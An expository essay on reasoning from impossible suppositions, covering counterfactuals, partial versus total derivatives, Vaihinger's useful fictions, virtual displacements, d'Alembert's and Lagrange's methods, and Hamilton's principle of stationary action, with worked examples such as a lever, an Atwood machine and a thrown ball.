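# Varying what cannot vary alone: impossible suppositions in physics, economics and decision theory

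## What it means to vary something that cannot vary alone

A buyer asks a valuer how much more a single-storey house would cost if it were one square metre larger and nothing else changed. If buyers in the area pay 3,000 euros for a square metre of floor and 500 for a square metre of garden, the valuer's answer is 3,000 euros. But the house and garden together fill a plot of fixed size, so another square metre of floor would take a square metre from the garden, and the price would rise by only 2,500 euros. The 3,000 euros is the extra price of a house that cannot exist on that plot, yet the valuer needs this figure to work out the 2,500.

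Scientists and philosophers often suppose a change that could not happen and draw from it a conclusion about the actual world. Physicists find the forces in a structure by supposing that its parts move while no time passes. Economists ask what would happen in one market if all the others did not change. Philosophers who study decisions ask what a person would have caused by making a choice that the past had already ruled out. In mechanics and economics the method has given many correct results, and people know a good deal about where it fails. It is much less clear whether the method works when the supposed change is a change in someone's choice.

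### Counterfactuals and determinism

A counterfactual is a statement of what would be true if something false were true, such as "if I had struck this match, it would have lit". Philosophers often use the word more widely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) includes sentences whose "if" part may well be true, such as the remark that if Jones had taken arsenic, he would have shown exactly the symptoms he is showing now. The narrower sense is enough for the suppositions of physicists and economists discussed above, which are all false.

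The match example comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who used it in 1947 to show how much a counterfactual leaves unsaid. A struck match lights only if there is oxygen around it, it is dry and the wind is low, and the list of such conditions has no obvious end. We cannot hold fixed every actual fact except that nobody struck the match, because one of those facts is that the match did not light. Goodman then suggested holding fixed only the facts that are "cotenable" with the striking, but noticed that he could explain this word only by asking which facts would still be true if someone struck the match. That is another counterfactual, so the explanation is circular.

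Most theorists now think that context plays a large part in determining what we hold fixed when we suppose something contrary to fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with an example from W. V. Quine. If Caesar had been in charge during the Korean War, would he have used the atom bomb or catapults? People can answer differently without being mistaken about Caesar or Korea. Someone discussing Caesar's brutality holds his character fixed, gives him a modern arsenal and answers "the bomb", while someone discussing his choice of weapons holds that fixed and answers "catapults".

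Determinism makes it harder to choose what to hold fixed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, the world is deterministic if, given the way things are at one time, the laws of nature fix what happens afterward. Smaller systems can be deterministic too, such as a computer program whose code and input allow only one output. Determinism does not imply that anyone can predict what will happen, since a chaotic system may follow exact laws even though no one inside the world could calculate what it will do. Determinism also differs from fatalism, the view that certain events will happen no matter what anyone does, because in a deterministic world people's actions can help bring about later events.

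Suppose a man called Ted walks to the fridge for a beer during a football game. If determinism is true, the state of the whole world in 1900 and the laws of nature together entail that he goes. The supposition that he stayed on the sofa contradicts that state and the laws taken together, so anyone who makes it must give up some of the past or some of the laws, or accept a contradiction. Changing Ted's act also doesn't settle what would happen next. *Causal Fictionalism* (Eagle 2023) points out that the laws of fundamental physics do not let a small region of space and time fix what happens later, because something from outside can always interfere. To work out what would follow under the laws, one must also say what the surroundings contain. Goodman's example of the match raises the same difficulty.

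Ted on the sofa is an example of an impossible variation, which is a supposed change that a system's laws, constraints or logic rule out, at least while other things stay the same. A change can be impossible in four ways.

- It breaks a constraint, that is, a condition that limits where a system can be or how it can move: a bead threaded on a stiff wire moves sideways off the wire.
- It breaks a law of nature: a ball that someone has thrown across a garden makes a loop in mid-air on its way down.
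- It changes one quantity while holding fixed others that are tied to it: the temperature of a sealed gas rises while its pressure and its volume stay the same.
- It contradicts logic or mathematics: Fermat's last theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved, is false.

These overlap, since the gas, for instance, also breaks a law of nature. How the impossibility could be removed matters more. Someone can cut the wire and free the bead, or let the gas push back a piston. Nobody can change the laws of nature, though on many accounts of laws they might have been different (on others they are in some sense necessary). No change of circumstances would make Fermat's theorem false. A counterfactual that starts from a logical, mathematical or metaphysical impossibility is called a counterpossible, and philosophers disagree about whether counterpossibles can be informative.

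### Partial and total derivatives

For quantities that are tied together, calculus gives an exact account of what "changing only one of them" means. A derivative is the rate at which one quantity changes as another does. Let

$$z = x + y$$

and let the system be such that $y$ is always twice $x$:

$$y = 2x.$$

Start at $x = 1$, so that $y = 2$ and $z = 3$. Now raise $x$ to 1.1 and hold $y$ at 2. Then $z$ rises to 3.1, which is as much as $x$ rose. The rate is 1, and this is the partial derivative of $z$ with respect to $x$, written $\partial z/\partial x$. Alternatively, raise $x$ to 1.1 and let $y$ follow, as it must in the real system, to 2.2. Then $z$ rises to 3.3, three times as much as $x$ rose. The rate is 3, and this is the total derivative, written $dz/dx$. One gets the total derivative from the partial ones by adding the direct effect of $x$ to the effect that passes through $y$:

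$$\frac{dz}{dx} = \frac{\partial z}{\partial x} + \frac{\partial z}{\partial y}\cdot\frac{dy}{dx} = 1 + 1\cdot 2 = 3.$$

The system can never be in the state $x = 1.1$, $y = 2$. The partial derivative therefore comes from an impossible variation, but it is still part of a correct calculation of what the system does. The same is true of the house. With the garden held fixed, a square metre of floor adds 3,000 euros. But each square metre of floor also removes a square metre of garden, worth 500 euros, so the total effect is 3,000 − 500 = 2,500 euros.

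So the question "what would happen to $z$ if $x$ changed?" has no answer until we say what is held fixed. With $y$ held fixed the answer is 1, with the rule $y = 2x$ held fixed it is 3, and no further study of $x$ would show that one of these is the real effect. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Non-Independent Variables* resolves the difficulty by writing next to each partial derivative which variables are held constant. Another MIT OpenCourseWare text, *18.02 Lecture 14* (2007), introduces non-independent variables with the pressure $P$, volume $V$ and temperature $T$ of a gas, which obey $PV = nRT$, where $n$ is the amount of gas and $R$ is a constant. Heating a gas in a rigid tank until its absolute temperature rises by one per cent also raises its pressure by one per cent. If the gas is instead under a piston that moves freely against a steady load, the same heating raises its volume by one per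 cent and leaves its pressure unchanged. Both are correct answers to "what does heating do to the pressure?", and an engineer can build both devices, but it is impossible to heat the gas while keeping both its volume and its pressure fixed.

The partial derivative came out as 1 because the formula $z = x + y$ also covers points where $y$ is not twice $x$. Suppose instead that someone has only watched the system run and has never seen it leave the line $y = 2x$. Their observations fit $z = x + y$, $z = 3x$ and $z = 1.5y$ equally well, since the three formulas give the same numbers on that line. Off the line the formulas differ, and their partial derivatives with respect to $x$ are 1, 3 and 0. MIT's course notes *Non-Independent Variables* warn that where a function exists only on the points that satisfy a constraint, such as the surface of a sphere, it may be impossible to vary one variable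 alone, and partial derivatives need extra care. An impossible variation has a definite result only if something besides the system's actual behaviour specifies how it would go. For the house, what buyers pay on other plots does this, but it is much harder to say what could do it for Ted.

### Small changes and large ones

In the example above the separate effects add up exactly, because $z$ is a plain sum. Usually they do not. Keep $y = 2x$ but let $z$ be the product $xy$, and again start at $x = 1$, $y = 2$, where $z$ is now 2. Raise $x$ by a small amount $h$, so that $y$ rises by $2h$. Then

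$$z = (1 + h)(2 + 2h) = 2 + 4h + 2h^2.$$

The term $4h$ is the first-order effect, the part proportional to the change. The term $2h^2$ is a second-order effect, which shrinks with the square of the change. The whole first-order effect is the sum of two impossible variations. Moving $x$ alone adds $2h$, and moving $y$ alone adds another $2h$, for a total of $4h$. This total omits the $2h^2$, which arises only when both quantities move at once.

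| Change in $x$ | True change in $z$ | Sum of the two separate changes | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 0.0402 | 0.04 | 0.0002 |

When $x$ doubles, a third of the true effect is missing. When $x$ rises by a hundredth, about half a per cent of the effect is missing, and this share goes to zero as the change gets smaller. One can therefore often vary the parts of a system one at a time, in ways the system does not allow, and still get the right rate of change, but the same procedure can give a badly wrong answer for a large change.

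Sometimes the first-order effect is zero, so a small displacement makes almost no difference. At the lowest point of the curve $z = x^2$, where $x = 0$, a step of 0.1 raises $z$ by 0.01, and a step of 0.01 raises it by 0.0001.

### Useful fictions

A useful fiction is a supposition that someone knows to be false, or even impossible, and drops before stating the conclusion. The partial derivatives are a clear example. The calculation uses points off the line $y = 2x$, but the resulting rate of 3 describes movement along the line. We can get the same rate using only points on the line by substituting $2x$ for $y$ at the start, which gives $z = 3x$.

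The idea goes back to the German philosopher Hans Vaihinger (1852–1933) and his book *The Philosophy of "As If"*, published in 1911 but largely written in the 1870s. Vaihinger argued that science, law and religion all depend on false or contradictory ideas, and that people may use such an idea because it is useful, as long as they do not take it to be true. He compared it to "a scaffolding afterwards to be demolished" (quoted in Podnieks 2021, *Philosophy of Modeling in the 1870s*).

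Vaihinger distinguished merely false suppositions from self-contradictory ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hans Vaihinger* explains that when astronomers treat the sun and the earth as points, the supposition is false but coherent, and it works because the sizes of the two bodies hardly affect the motion in question. A geometer who treats a circle as a polygon supposes something impossible, but Vaihinger thought that Archimedes had found the circle's area this way. Because the result must be free of contradiction, Vaihinger held that the contradictory idea has to drop out of the reasoning before the end.

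Vaihinger saw contradictions nearly everywhere in mathematics, and here he went too far. Podnieks traces most of them to a habit of carrying every old principle over into a new setting. For example, a point-like atom with mass would have infinite density, which is absurd if every body must have a finite density. A physicist who does not apply density to points avoids the contradiction. Einstein made a similar complaint in a 1919 letter to Vaihinger, writing that he could see no contradiction in the concept of a point within its own system. Partial derivatives can be handled the same way. Someone taking one does not assert all at once that $x$ changes, $y$ stays the same, and $y$ is always $2x$, which would be a contradiction. They set the rule $y = 2x$ aside for that step and bring it back when adding up the effects. When one supposes that a false theorem is true, it is far from obvious which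 principle to set aside.

Vaihinger also counted free will among the contradictory fictions. He believed that human actions obey unalterable laws like everything else, and that people invented the idea of freedom to justify criminal punishment. Once the law is in place, he thought, the idea is no longer needed. This is less convincing than the case of the planets. An astronomer can check a predicted position with a telescope, and that test doesn't depend on treating the planet as a point. It is hard to see what could show that a punishment is justified once the freedom that was supposed to justify it is removed.

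The contrast suggests what to ask about any impossible variation. There are four questions, and for the house they all have plain answers.

1. What does the reasoner vary? The floor area.
2. What does the reasoner hold fixed? The garden, the location and everything else that buyers pay for, but not, for the moment, the rule that house and garden fill the plot.
3. What conclusion does the reasoner draw? That one more square metre of floor, built on this plot, would raise the price by 2,500 euros.
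4. How can someone check that conclusion without the fiction? By comparing the sale prices of similar houses that stand on plots of the same size and differ in floor area.

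## Virtual displacements: moving a body while time stands still

Mechanics has used impossible variations for about three hundred years. An engineer can find an unknown force in a stationary structure by supposing that its parts move a very small distance and adding up the work that the forces would do. This supposed movement is called a virtual displacement, an infinitesimal change of position with the constraints frozen at one instant. In some problems the movement could actually happen, but in others it is impossible because it would have to take place in no time.

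### Constraint forces

Physicists write a constraint on position as an equation,

$$f(\mathbf r_1,\dots,\mathbf r_N,t)=0,$$

where $\mathbf r_k$ is the position of the $k$-th of $N$ particles and $t$ is the time. For a body on a table of height $h$ the equation is $z-h=0$, where $z$ is the height of the body. Time appears in the general form because some constraints move.

The table keeps the body from falling by pushing it upward. Such a push is a constraint force, and Newton's second law for each particle has to include it:

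$$m_k\mathbf a_k=\mathbf F_k+\mathbf R_k.$$

Here $m_k$ is the particle's mass, $\mathbf a_k$ its acceleration, $\mathbf F_k$ the applied force on it, such as gravity, and $\mathbf R_k$ the constraint force.

According to *Between Laws and Models* (Butterfield 2004), constraints cause two difficulties. The positions of the parts are no longer independent, so we cannot imagine varying one while all the others stay fixed. The constraint forces are also generally unknown. We can look up a body's weight, but a table pushes with whatever force it takes to hold up the things on it, and in a complicated machine such forces are hard to work out in advance.

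For systems in equilibrium, the principle of virtual work gets rid of the unknown forces. Work is force multiplied by the distance moved in the direction of the force, and it is negative when the movement goes against the force. If the total force on every particle is zero, the total work on any displacement is zero too. Now suppose that the constraint forces, taken together, would do no work. Then the work of the applied forces must be zero by itself:

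$$\sum_k \mathbf F_k\cdot\delta\mathbf r_k=0.$$

The symbol $\delta$, which Lagrange introduced, marks a virtual change, while $d$ marks a real one. Physicists call constraints ideal if the constraint forces together do no work on any virtual displacement. With ideal constraints, and under some further conditions, a system is in equilibrium if the applied forces would do no work on any virtual displacement.

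### A lever in balance

A light, straight lever rests on a pivot. A weight of 100 N hangs 2 m to the left of the pivot, and a weight of 400 N hangs 0.5 m to the right. Suppose that the lever turns by a tiny angle $\varepsilon$, in radians, so that the left end goes down. The left weight falls by $2\varepsilon$ metres and the right weight rises by $0.5\varepsilon$ metres, so the work done by gravity is

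$$100\cdot 2\varepsilon-400\cdot 0.5\varepsilon=200\varepsilon-200\varepsilon=0.$$

The lever is in balance. With 300 N on the right instead of 400 N, the sum would be $50\varepsilon$ and the left end would sink. The calculation omits the force at the pivot because the pivot does not move, so that force does no work.

This lever does not turn, but a light touch would turn it, so the supposition that it turns is false but not impossible. *Conservation of Energy*, in The Feynman Lectures on Physics, includes a similar case, a bar hinged at one end and held up at the other by a weight on a pulley. The bar carries one load at its middle and another a quarter of the way from the hinge. If the weight went down a little, the middle of the bar would rise half as far and the quarter point a quarter as far. For the bar to balance, the weight must therefore equal half the middle load plus a quarter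 of the other. Feynman then extends the method to bridges, where we imagine that a structure moves slightly though it is "not really moving or even movable".

### A rising platform

A body of 1 kg stands on a smooth, level platform that rises at a steady 2 m/s. The body does not accelerate, so the constraint force, which is the platform's upward push, equals the body's weight, about 9.8 N. In 0.1 s the platform carries the body up 0.2 m, and over this real displacement the constraint force does $9.8\times 0.2=1.96$ joules of work.

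To find the virtual displacements, we freeze the platform at one instant and consider how the body could move sideways along its surface. The platform's push is vertical, so it does no work on a sideways displacement.

No body could move in this way. If no time passes, the body would have to move at infinite speed. If 0.1 s passes and the body moves only sideways, it ends up 0.2 m below the platform's surface. The real displacement is not a virtual one, because it goes upward. Butterfield remarks that this does not conflict with the old principle that whatever is actual is possible. A virtual displacement has to be possible under the constraints at a single instant, and the real displacement takes longer than an instant.

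The equations show exactly what the freezing removes. Measured in metres and seconds from the start, the constraint is $z-2t=0$. A displacement that the constraint allows over a short time $dt$ satisfies $dz-2\,dt=0$, whereas a virtual displacement satisfies $\delta z=0$. In general, for each constraint $f$,

$$\text{allowed:}\quad \sum_k\frac{\partial f}{\partial\mathbf r_k}\cdot d\mathbf r_k+\frac{\partial f}{\partial t}\,dt=0,$$

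$$\text{virtual:}\quad \sum_k\frac{\partial f}{\partial\mathbf r_k}\cdot\delta\mathbf r_k=0.$$

The two equations differ only in the time term, which is missing when position varies while time is held fixed. We took the same step to find the partial derivative of $z=x+y$, varying $x$ and holding $y$ fixed even though the two are tied together. If a constraint does not change with time, the missing term is zero anyway, and the two equations agree.

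The supposition also holds the forces fixed. The book chapter *The Principle of Virtual Work* requires that a virtual displacement neither cause a force nor result from one. A real sideways movement would compress a spring beside the body and change the spring's force, but a virtual displacement leaves every force as it is at that instant.

### Do virtual displacements obey the constraints?

Textbooks disagree about whether virtual displacements must satisfy the constraints. Ray and Shamanna (2005), in *On Virtual Displacement and Virtual Work in Lagrangian Dynamics*, collected six statements implying that they do and six implying that they need not. One statement in each list comes from Arnold Sommerfeld's well-known textbook.

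Some of this conflict is only apparent. Several authors on the second list wrote that a virtual displacement need not match any actual motion, which is true of many displacements that obey the constraints. But one author wrote that virtual displacements do not violate the constraints, and another that they do not necessarily conform to them. On the rising platform, both are partly right, because a sideways displacement satisfies the constraint as it stands at one instant but violates it as soon as time passes.

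Ray and Shamanna also found the phrase "without any passage of time" puzzling for students. The confusion is reasonable, because if position is a continuous function of time, it doesn't change when no time passes.

They repair the definition by bringing in two displacements. A virtual displacement, on their account, is the difference between two displacements that the constraints allow over the same short interval:

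$$\delta\mathbf r_k=d\mathbf r_k-d\mathbf r'_k.$$

Suppose that in 0.1 s a body on the platform could slide either 0.05 m to the right or 0.03 m to the left, rising 0.2 m in both cases. Subtracting the second displacement from the first cancels the rise and leaves 0.08 m to the right. Both allowed displacements satisfy the equation containing the time term, with the same interval $dt$, so subtracting one equation from the other likewise cancels that term.

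This definition doesn't require time to stop. Each of the two displacements could happen if the body had the right sideways speed, though at most one of them will. The impossible movement is the difference between two possible ones, just as the rate of 3 for $z=x+y$ could be found without leaving the line $y=2x$. Ray and Shamanna check the definition on a pendulum whose support is rising. The string's pull does work over the bob's real displacement, because the support drags the bob along with it. But the difference between two allowed displacements is always at right angles to the string, so the pull does no work over it.

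The repair does not cover a rigid bridge fixed at both ends. The bridge's only allowed displacement is zero, so the difference between any two allowed displacements is also zero. To learn anything about the bridge's supports from an imagined motion, we have to suppose that one of them gives way.

### The missing equations

So far the zero-work condition may look like a convenience. A count of unknowns suggests that the problem cannot be solved without something like it. Ray and Shamanna (2003), in *Virtual Displacement in Lagrangian Dynamics*, made the count for constraints on position. With $N$ particles in three dimensions there are $3N$ coordinates and $3N$ components of constraint force to find, which makes $6N$ unknowns. Newton's second law supplies $3N$ equations and the $s$ constraints supply $s$ more. That leaves a shortage of

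$$6N-(3N+s)=3N-s.$$

For the single body on the platform there are six unknowns and four equations, so two equations are missing. It is easy to see what they are about. The height of the platform fixes the vertical part of its push, but nothing said so far rules out a sideways push, which has two horizontal components $R_x$ and $R_y$. The condition of zero virtual work is

$$R_x\,\delta x+R_y\,\delta y=0,$$

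and since we may choose $\delta x$ and $\delta y$ as we like, both components must be zero. The two missing equations amount to the information that the platform is smooth.

The same thing happens in larger systems. The virtual displacements have $3N$ components with $s$ relations among them, so $3N-s$ components are free. Each free component yields one equation, so the condition supplies exactly as many equations as were missing.

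### From balance to motion

For bodies that accelerate, we take Newton's second law, multiply it by a virtual displacement and add up over all the particles. If the constraints are ideal, the constraint forces drop out again:

$$\sum_k(\mathbf F_k-m_k\mathbf a_k)\cdot\delta\mathbf r_k=0.$$

This is d'Alembert's principle. It has the same form as the condition for balance, with the negative of mass times acceleration, $-m_k\mathbf a_k$, added as if it were another force.

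Take two bodies of 3 kg and 1 kg that hang from the ends of a string over a light, frictionless pulley. This device is an Atwood machine. Let $a$ be the downward acceleration of the heavier body and $g$ the acceleration of free fall, 9.8 m/s². If the heavier body moves down by $\delta$, the lighter one moves up by $\delta$, and the principle gives

$$(3g-3a)\,\delta+(-g-a)\,\delta=0,$$

so $a=g/2=4.9$ m/s². We never needed the tension in the string. Afterwards we can work it out from the motion of either body, and it comes to 14.7 N.

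Several textbook authors, including Cornelius Lanczos, mistakenly wrote that each constraint force is perpendicular to the virtual displacement of its own particle. That holds for one particle, but de Castro points out in *Ideal Constraints* that it can fail for two. Only the total work done by the constraint forces has to be zero. In the Atwood machine, the string pulls both bodies upward, along the line on which they move, so it does work of $-14.7\,\delta$ on the heavier body and $+14.7\,\delta$ on the lighter one.

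Histories usually date Johann Bernoulli's principle of virtual velocities to 1717, d'Alembert's treatise on dynamics to 1743 and Lagrange's *Mécanique analytique* to 1788. *John Bernoulli and the Principle of Virtual Work*, a chapter on the history of mechanics, traces Bernoulli's idea to letters of 1714 and 1715. Eighteenth-century scientists did not yet have the modern concept of mechanical work. Ray and Shamanna say that Bernoulli and d'Alembert proposed the principle for systems at rest and that Lagrange extended it to motion, while the history chapter credits d'Alembert with recasting problems of motion as problems of balance.

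Lagrange's next step deals with the positions that cannot vary alone. He described the system by new coordinates $q_1,\dots,q_n$ that can. For a pendulum swinging in a plane, the horizontal and vertical positions of the bob depend on each other, but a single angle $\theta$ describes the bob's position completely and is free to take any value. A virtual displacement is then a sum of small changes in the new coordinates,

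$$\delta\mathbf r_k=\sum_j\frac{\partial\mathbf r_k}{\partial q_j}\,\delta q_j.$$

We put this into d'Alembert's principle and, after some algebra, find

$$\sum_j\left(Q_j+\frac{\partial T}{\partial q_j}-\frac{dp_j}{dt}\right)\delta q_j=0,$$

where $T$ is the kinetic energy, $\dot q_j$ is the rate at which $q_j$ changes, $p_j$ stands for $\partial T/\partial\dot q_j$, and $Q_j$ is the work the applied forces would do per unit change in $q_j$. Because the new coordinates are independent, we may vary one of them and leave the rest alone, so each bracket must be zero separately. If the applied forces come from a potential energy $V$ that depends only on position, we can write $L=T-V$ and obtain Lagrange's equations:

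$$\frac{d}{dt}\frac{\partial L}{\partial\dot q_j}-\frac{\partial L}{\partial q_j}=0.$$

A pendulum of length $\ell$ and mass $m$ has kinetic energy $T=\tfrac12 m\ell^2\dot\theta^2$ and potential energy $V=-mg\ell\cos\theta$. Lagrange's equation gives its angular acceleration, $\ddot\theta=-(g/\ell)\sin\theta$, without including the pull of the string. Hamilton's principle of 1834 leads to the same equations by comparing whole paths.

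### Lagrange multipliers

Sometimes the engineer does want to know the constraint force, for instance to choose a pivot that will not break. We then suppose that the constraint gives way. Let the pivot sink by a small distance $\delta$, so that the whole lever goes down without turning. Gravity does $100\,\delta+400\,\delta$ joules of work on the two weights. The pivot pushes up with a force $R$ as the lever goes down, so it does $-R\,\delta$ joules of work. The lever is in equilibrium, so the total work is zero and $R=500$ N.

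Lagrange's method of multipliers does this for all the constraints at once. It introduces one unknown number $\lambda_i$ for each constraint $f_i$ and writes the constraint forces as

$$\mathbf R_k=\sum_i\lambda_i\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial\mathbf r_k}.$$

The derivative gives the direction in which a displacement would break the constraint most directly, and the multiplier gives the strength of the force in that direction. On the platform, where $f=z-2t$, that direction is straight up, and the vertical equation of motion is $m\ddot z=-mg+\lambda$. The body rises at a steady speed, so $\ddot z=0$ and $\lambda=mg=9.8$ N.

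Once the multipliers are in the equations, we can treat all $3N$ coordinates as if each could vary alone, even though the constraints forbid this. There are now $3N+s$ unknowns, the coordinates and the multipliers, and as many equations. As Butterfield explains, the constraint forces take whatever values maintain the constraints. Economists use multipliers, through the envelope theorem, to calculate how much loosening a limit is worth.

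A perfectly rigid platform is an idealisation, so supposing that a constraint gives way slightly is closer to the truth than supposing that it holds exactly. A real platform bends or compresses a little under the body, and this is how it pushes back. Butterfield notes that real constrained systems can depart slightly from their constraints, and that mathematicians have proved theorems in which the motion approaches the ideal constrained motion as the constraint forces become infinitely strong.

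Rigidity can even leave the forces undetermined. On a square table with four rigid legs, we could add 10 N to the load on each of two diagonally opposite legs and take 10 N off each of the others, and the table would still be in balance. Many sets of multipliers therefore satisfy the equations. To find the actual forces, an engineer has to know how much each leg compresses under load.

### Where the method fails

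The displacement has to be small. A bead weighing 10 N is in equilibrium at the bottom of a circular wire of radius 1 m, but if it moves 0.1 m along the wire, it rises by about 0.005 m and gravity does about −0.05 joules of work. The work is zero only to first order in the displacement, which is all the principle requires. This restriction is easy to miss with a straight lever, because its two ends move in proportion even when it turns a long way.

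The displacement should also be reversible. A ball on the floor can move up but not down. Gravity does negative work during a small upward displacement, yet the ball is in equilibrium. With one-sided constraints like this, the equation has to become an inequality, and the ball stays at rest because gravity does no positive work during any displacement the ball can make.

Sliding friction is a more serious problem because it acts along the surface, in the directions a body can move. Udwadia and Kalaba, in *Nonideal Constraints and Lagrangian Dynamics* (2000), work through the case of a bead on a straight, sloping wire. Suppose a 1 kg bead slides down a 30-degree slope with a coefficient of friction of 0.2. Gravity pulls it along the wire with 4.9 N and friction holds it back with about 1.7 N, so it accelerates at 3.2 m/s². Someone who assumed that the wire does no virtual work would predict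 4.9 m/s², which is more than 50% too high.

Textbooks have often left out friction. Udwadia and Kalaba (2002), in *On the foundations of analytical dynamics*, quote two standard works, by Herbert Goldstein and by L. A. Pars, that exclude systems with friction. Friction can instead be counted as an applied force, but its size depends on the force pressing the surfaces together, which is one of the constraint forces the method was supposed to avoid.

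Udwadia and Kalaba amend the principle instead. They allow the constraint forces to do virtual work, provided that someone specifies how much:

$$\sum_k\mathbf R_k\cdot\delta\mathbf r_k=\sum_k\mathbf C_k\cdot\delta\mathbf r_k.$$

For the bead, $\mathbf C$ is the friction. If $\mathbf C$ is zero, the amended principle reduces to d'Alembert's. In general, the full constraint force is the force that an ideal constraint would exert plus a correction. Udwadia and Kalaba prove that the amended principle also allows only one acceleration.

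That result weakens Ray and Shamanna's claim that the zero-work condition is necessary to make the problem solvable. They showed by counting that $3N-s$ equations are missing, but these equations need not set the virtual work to zero, since a law of friction can supply just as many.

Constraints on velocity, such as the requirement that a wheel roll without slipping, make it harder to choose the right virtual displacements. *Equations of motion for general nonholonomic systems from the d'Alembert principle* (2024) describes the choice as an open question for the general case.

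### A law, a definition or a condition

Physicists disagree about what kind of statement the zero-work principle is. Lanczos made it a postulate of mechanics. Sommerfeld also called it a postulate, but added that he had no wish to prove it in general and regarded it "practically as definition of a mechanical system". Ray and Shamanna use it to define a special class of constraints, called ideal constraints.

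The principle that constraint forces do no virtual work is most useful as a condition that some constraints meet very nearly and others do not. It is false as a law about all constraints, because friction violates it. We can make it true by definition if we apply it only to ideal constraints, but then it doesn't tell us whether a particular platform is ideal. Other laws sometimes settle whether a constraint is ideal. De Castro argues that the forces between the particles of a rigid body do zero total virtual work, because the forces between any two particles are equal, opposite and directed along the line that joins them, and the distance between the particles never changes. No such argument is available for the contact between a body and a platform, so somebody has to measure the sideways force. Udwadia and Kalaba say that information about constraint forces usually does come from experiments.

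The principle can serve as a condition only if we know which displacements are virtual before we know the forces. Ray and Shamanna consider a student who defines virtual displacements as those on which the constraint forces do no work. Under that definition, no experiment could count against the principle, because any displacement on which those forces did work would not be virtual. Their own definition avoids this problem because it uses only the constraint equations.

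Butterfield points out that the definition of ideal constraints is counterfactual: their forces *would* do no work in a virtual displacement. The platform's push, for example, would do no work if the body moved sideways while the platform stood still. The supposition keeps the force exactly as it is, so this statement is true just because the actual push, at that instant, is at right angles to the surface. We can check this with a force gauge while the platform goes on rising. Taken literally, the statement is about a movement that takes no time, and it is hard to say what else would be true in a world where bodies moved like that, but we don't need to know this to tell whether the statement is true.

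## Least action: comparing the real path with paths that break the law of motion

Hamilton's principle extends the idea of a virtual displacement from one instant to a whole motion. We fix where a system is at two moments, imagine different paths between them, and work out a single number, the action, for each path. The action is the kinetic energy $T$ minus the potential energy $V$, added up over time:

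$$S=\int_{t_1}^{t_2}(T-V)\,dt.$$

According to the principle, the real path makes the action stationary, meaning a small change of path has no first-order effect on $S$. Physicists write this as $\delta S=0$. The older name, "principle of least action", is slightly misleading because the action does not have to be a minimum.

### A ball thrown into the air

Someone throws a 1 kg ball straight up and catches it at the same height 2 s later. With $g=10$ m/s², its height in metres is

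$$y=10t-5t^2,$$

so it leaves the hand at 10 m/s and peaks at 5 m. Now imagine rival paths that are $(1+e)$ times as high at every moment. If $e=0.1$, the ball peaks at 5.5 m and still returns after 2 s. The velocity on a rival path is $(1+e)(10-10t)$, so the two parts of the action are

$$\int_0^2 T\,dt=\tfrac12(1+e)^2\int_0^2(10-10t)^2\,dt=33.3\,(1+e)^2,$$

$$\int_0^2 V\,dt=10\,(1+e)\int_0^2(10t-5t^2)\,dt=66.7\,(1+e).$$

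Subtracting the second from the first gives

$$S=33.3\,(e^2-1).$$

The real path has an action of −33.3 joule-seconds. The action is 0.33 joule-seconds greater for a path 10% higher, and only 0.0033 greater for a path 1% higher. The action has no term proportional to $e$, so it is stationary at $e=0$.

Only one path that starts in the hand and ends there 2 s later obeys Newton's law, so all the rival paths break it. On the path that peaks at 5.5 m, for example, the ball accelerates downward at 11 m/s², although gravity is the only force on it and produces an acceleration of 10 m/s². A real ball thrown hard enough to reach 5.5 m would come back after about 2.1 s.

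Comparing the real path with higher and lower copies of itself is not enough to find the law, however. Suppose we had guessed that the ball's height follows half a sine wave, $y=k\sin(\pi t/2)$. Among paths of this shape the action is stationary at $k=5.16$, but no ball moves like that. The action there is −32.9, and we could lower it by changing the shape. We therefore have to allow every smooth rival. Add to the real path a small change $\alpha\,\eta(t)$, where $\eta$ is any smooth function that is zero at both ends. After an integration by parts, the first-order change in the action is

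$$\alpha\int_0^2(\dot y\,\dot\eta-10\,\eta)\,dt=-\alpha\int_0^2(\ddot y+10)\,\eta\,dt.$$

This is zero for every choice of $\eta$ only if $\ddot y=-10$ at every moment, which is Newton's law for the ball. We found the law by comparing the real path with paths that break it.

### Three grades of supposition

Butterfield (2003), in *Some Aspects of Modality in Analytical Mechanics*, sorts the suppositions that physicists make into three grades, according to what they change.

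1. The mildest changes only the state of the system, and with it the system's history. The ball leaves the hand at 12 m/s instead of 10.
2. A stronger one changes the physical problem, such as the forces or the number of moving parts, but keeps the laws. The ball hangs from a spring, or there are 5,000 balls.
3. The strongest changes the laws of motion. The ball peaks at 5.5 m and returns after 2 s with only gravity acting on it.

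Hamilton's principle needs the strongest grade because the rival paths do not obey the actual law, even though nobody writes down an alternative law or calculates with one. Butterfield calls such paths "contralegal".

He concedes that the line between changing the forces and changing the laws is not sharp, because some set of forces would generally produce any given smooth path. A launch at 11 m/s and an extra downward push of 1 N would send the ball along the path that peaks at 5.5 m. When we use Hamilton's principle, though, we leave out this push and calculate the rival path's action with gravity's as the only potential energy, as we do for the real path.

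Hamiltonian mechanics uses an even stranger variation. It describes the ball by its height $y$ and its momentum $p$, and replaces $T-V$ in the integral by

$$p\,\dot y-\frac{p^2}{2m}-mgy.$$

We now vary $y$ and $p$ separately, even though the momentum of a real ball is always its mass times its velocity. Butterfield calls these variations "doubly contralegal". At launch the ball has a velocity of 10 m/s and a momentum of 10 kg m/s. Suppose its momentum were 11 while its velocity stayed at 10. The expression would fall from 50 to 49.5, and with a momentum of 10.1 only to 49.995. A small change in $p$ has no first-order effect only where $p=m\dot y$, as it is here. So we set aside the rule connecting momentum and velocity in order to vary $p$, and then recover it from the comparison.

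### What makes the principle true

It seems odd to state a law about the actual world by mentioning motions that never happen. Many philosophers hold that only actual facts can make an actual truth true. Butterfield considers three ways to defend Hamilton's principle against this worry: vindicate these possible motions, eliminate them, or eliminate them but show that they are still useful.

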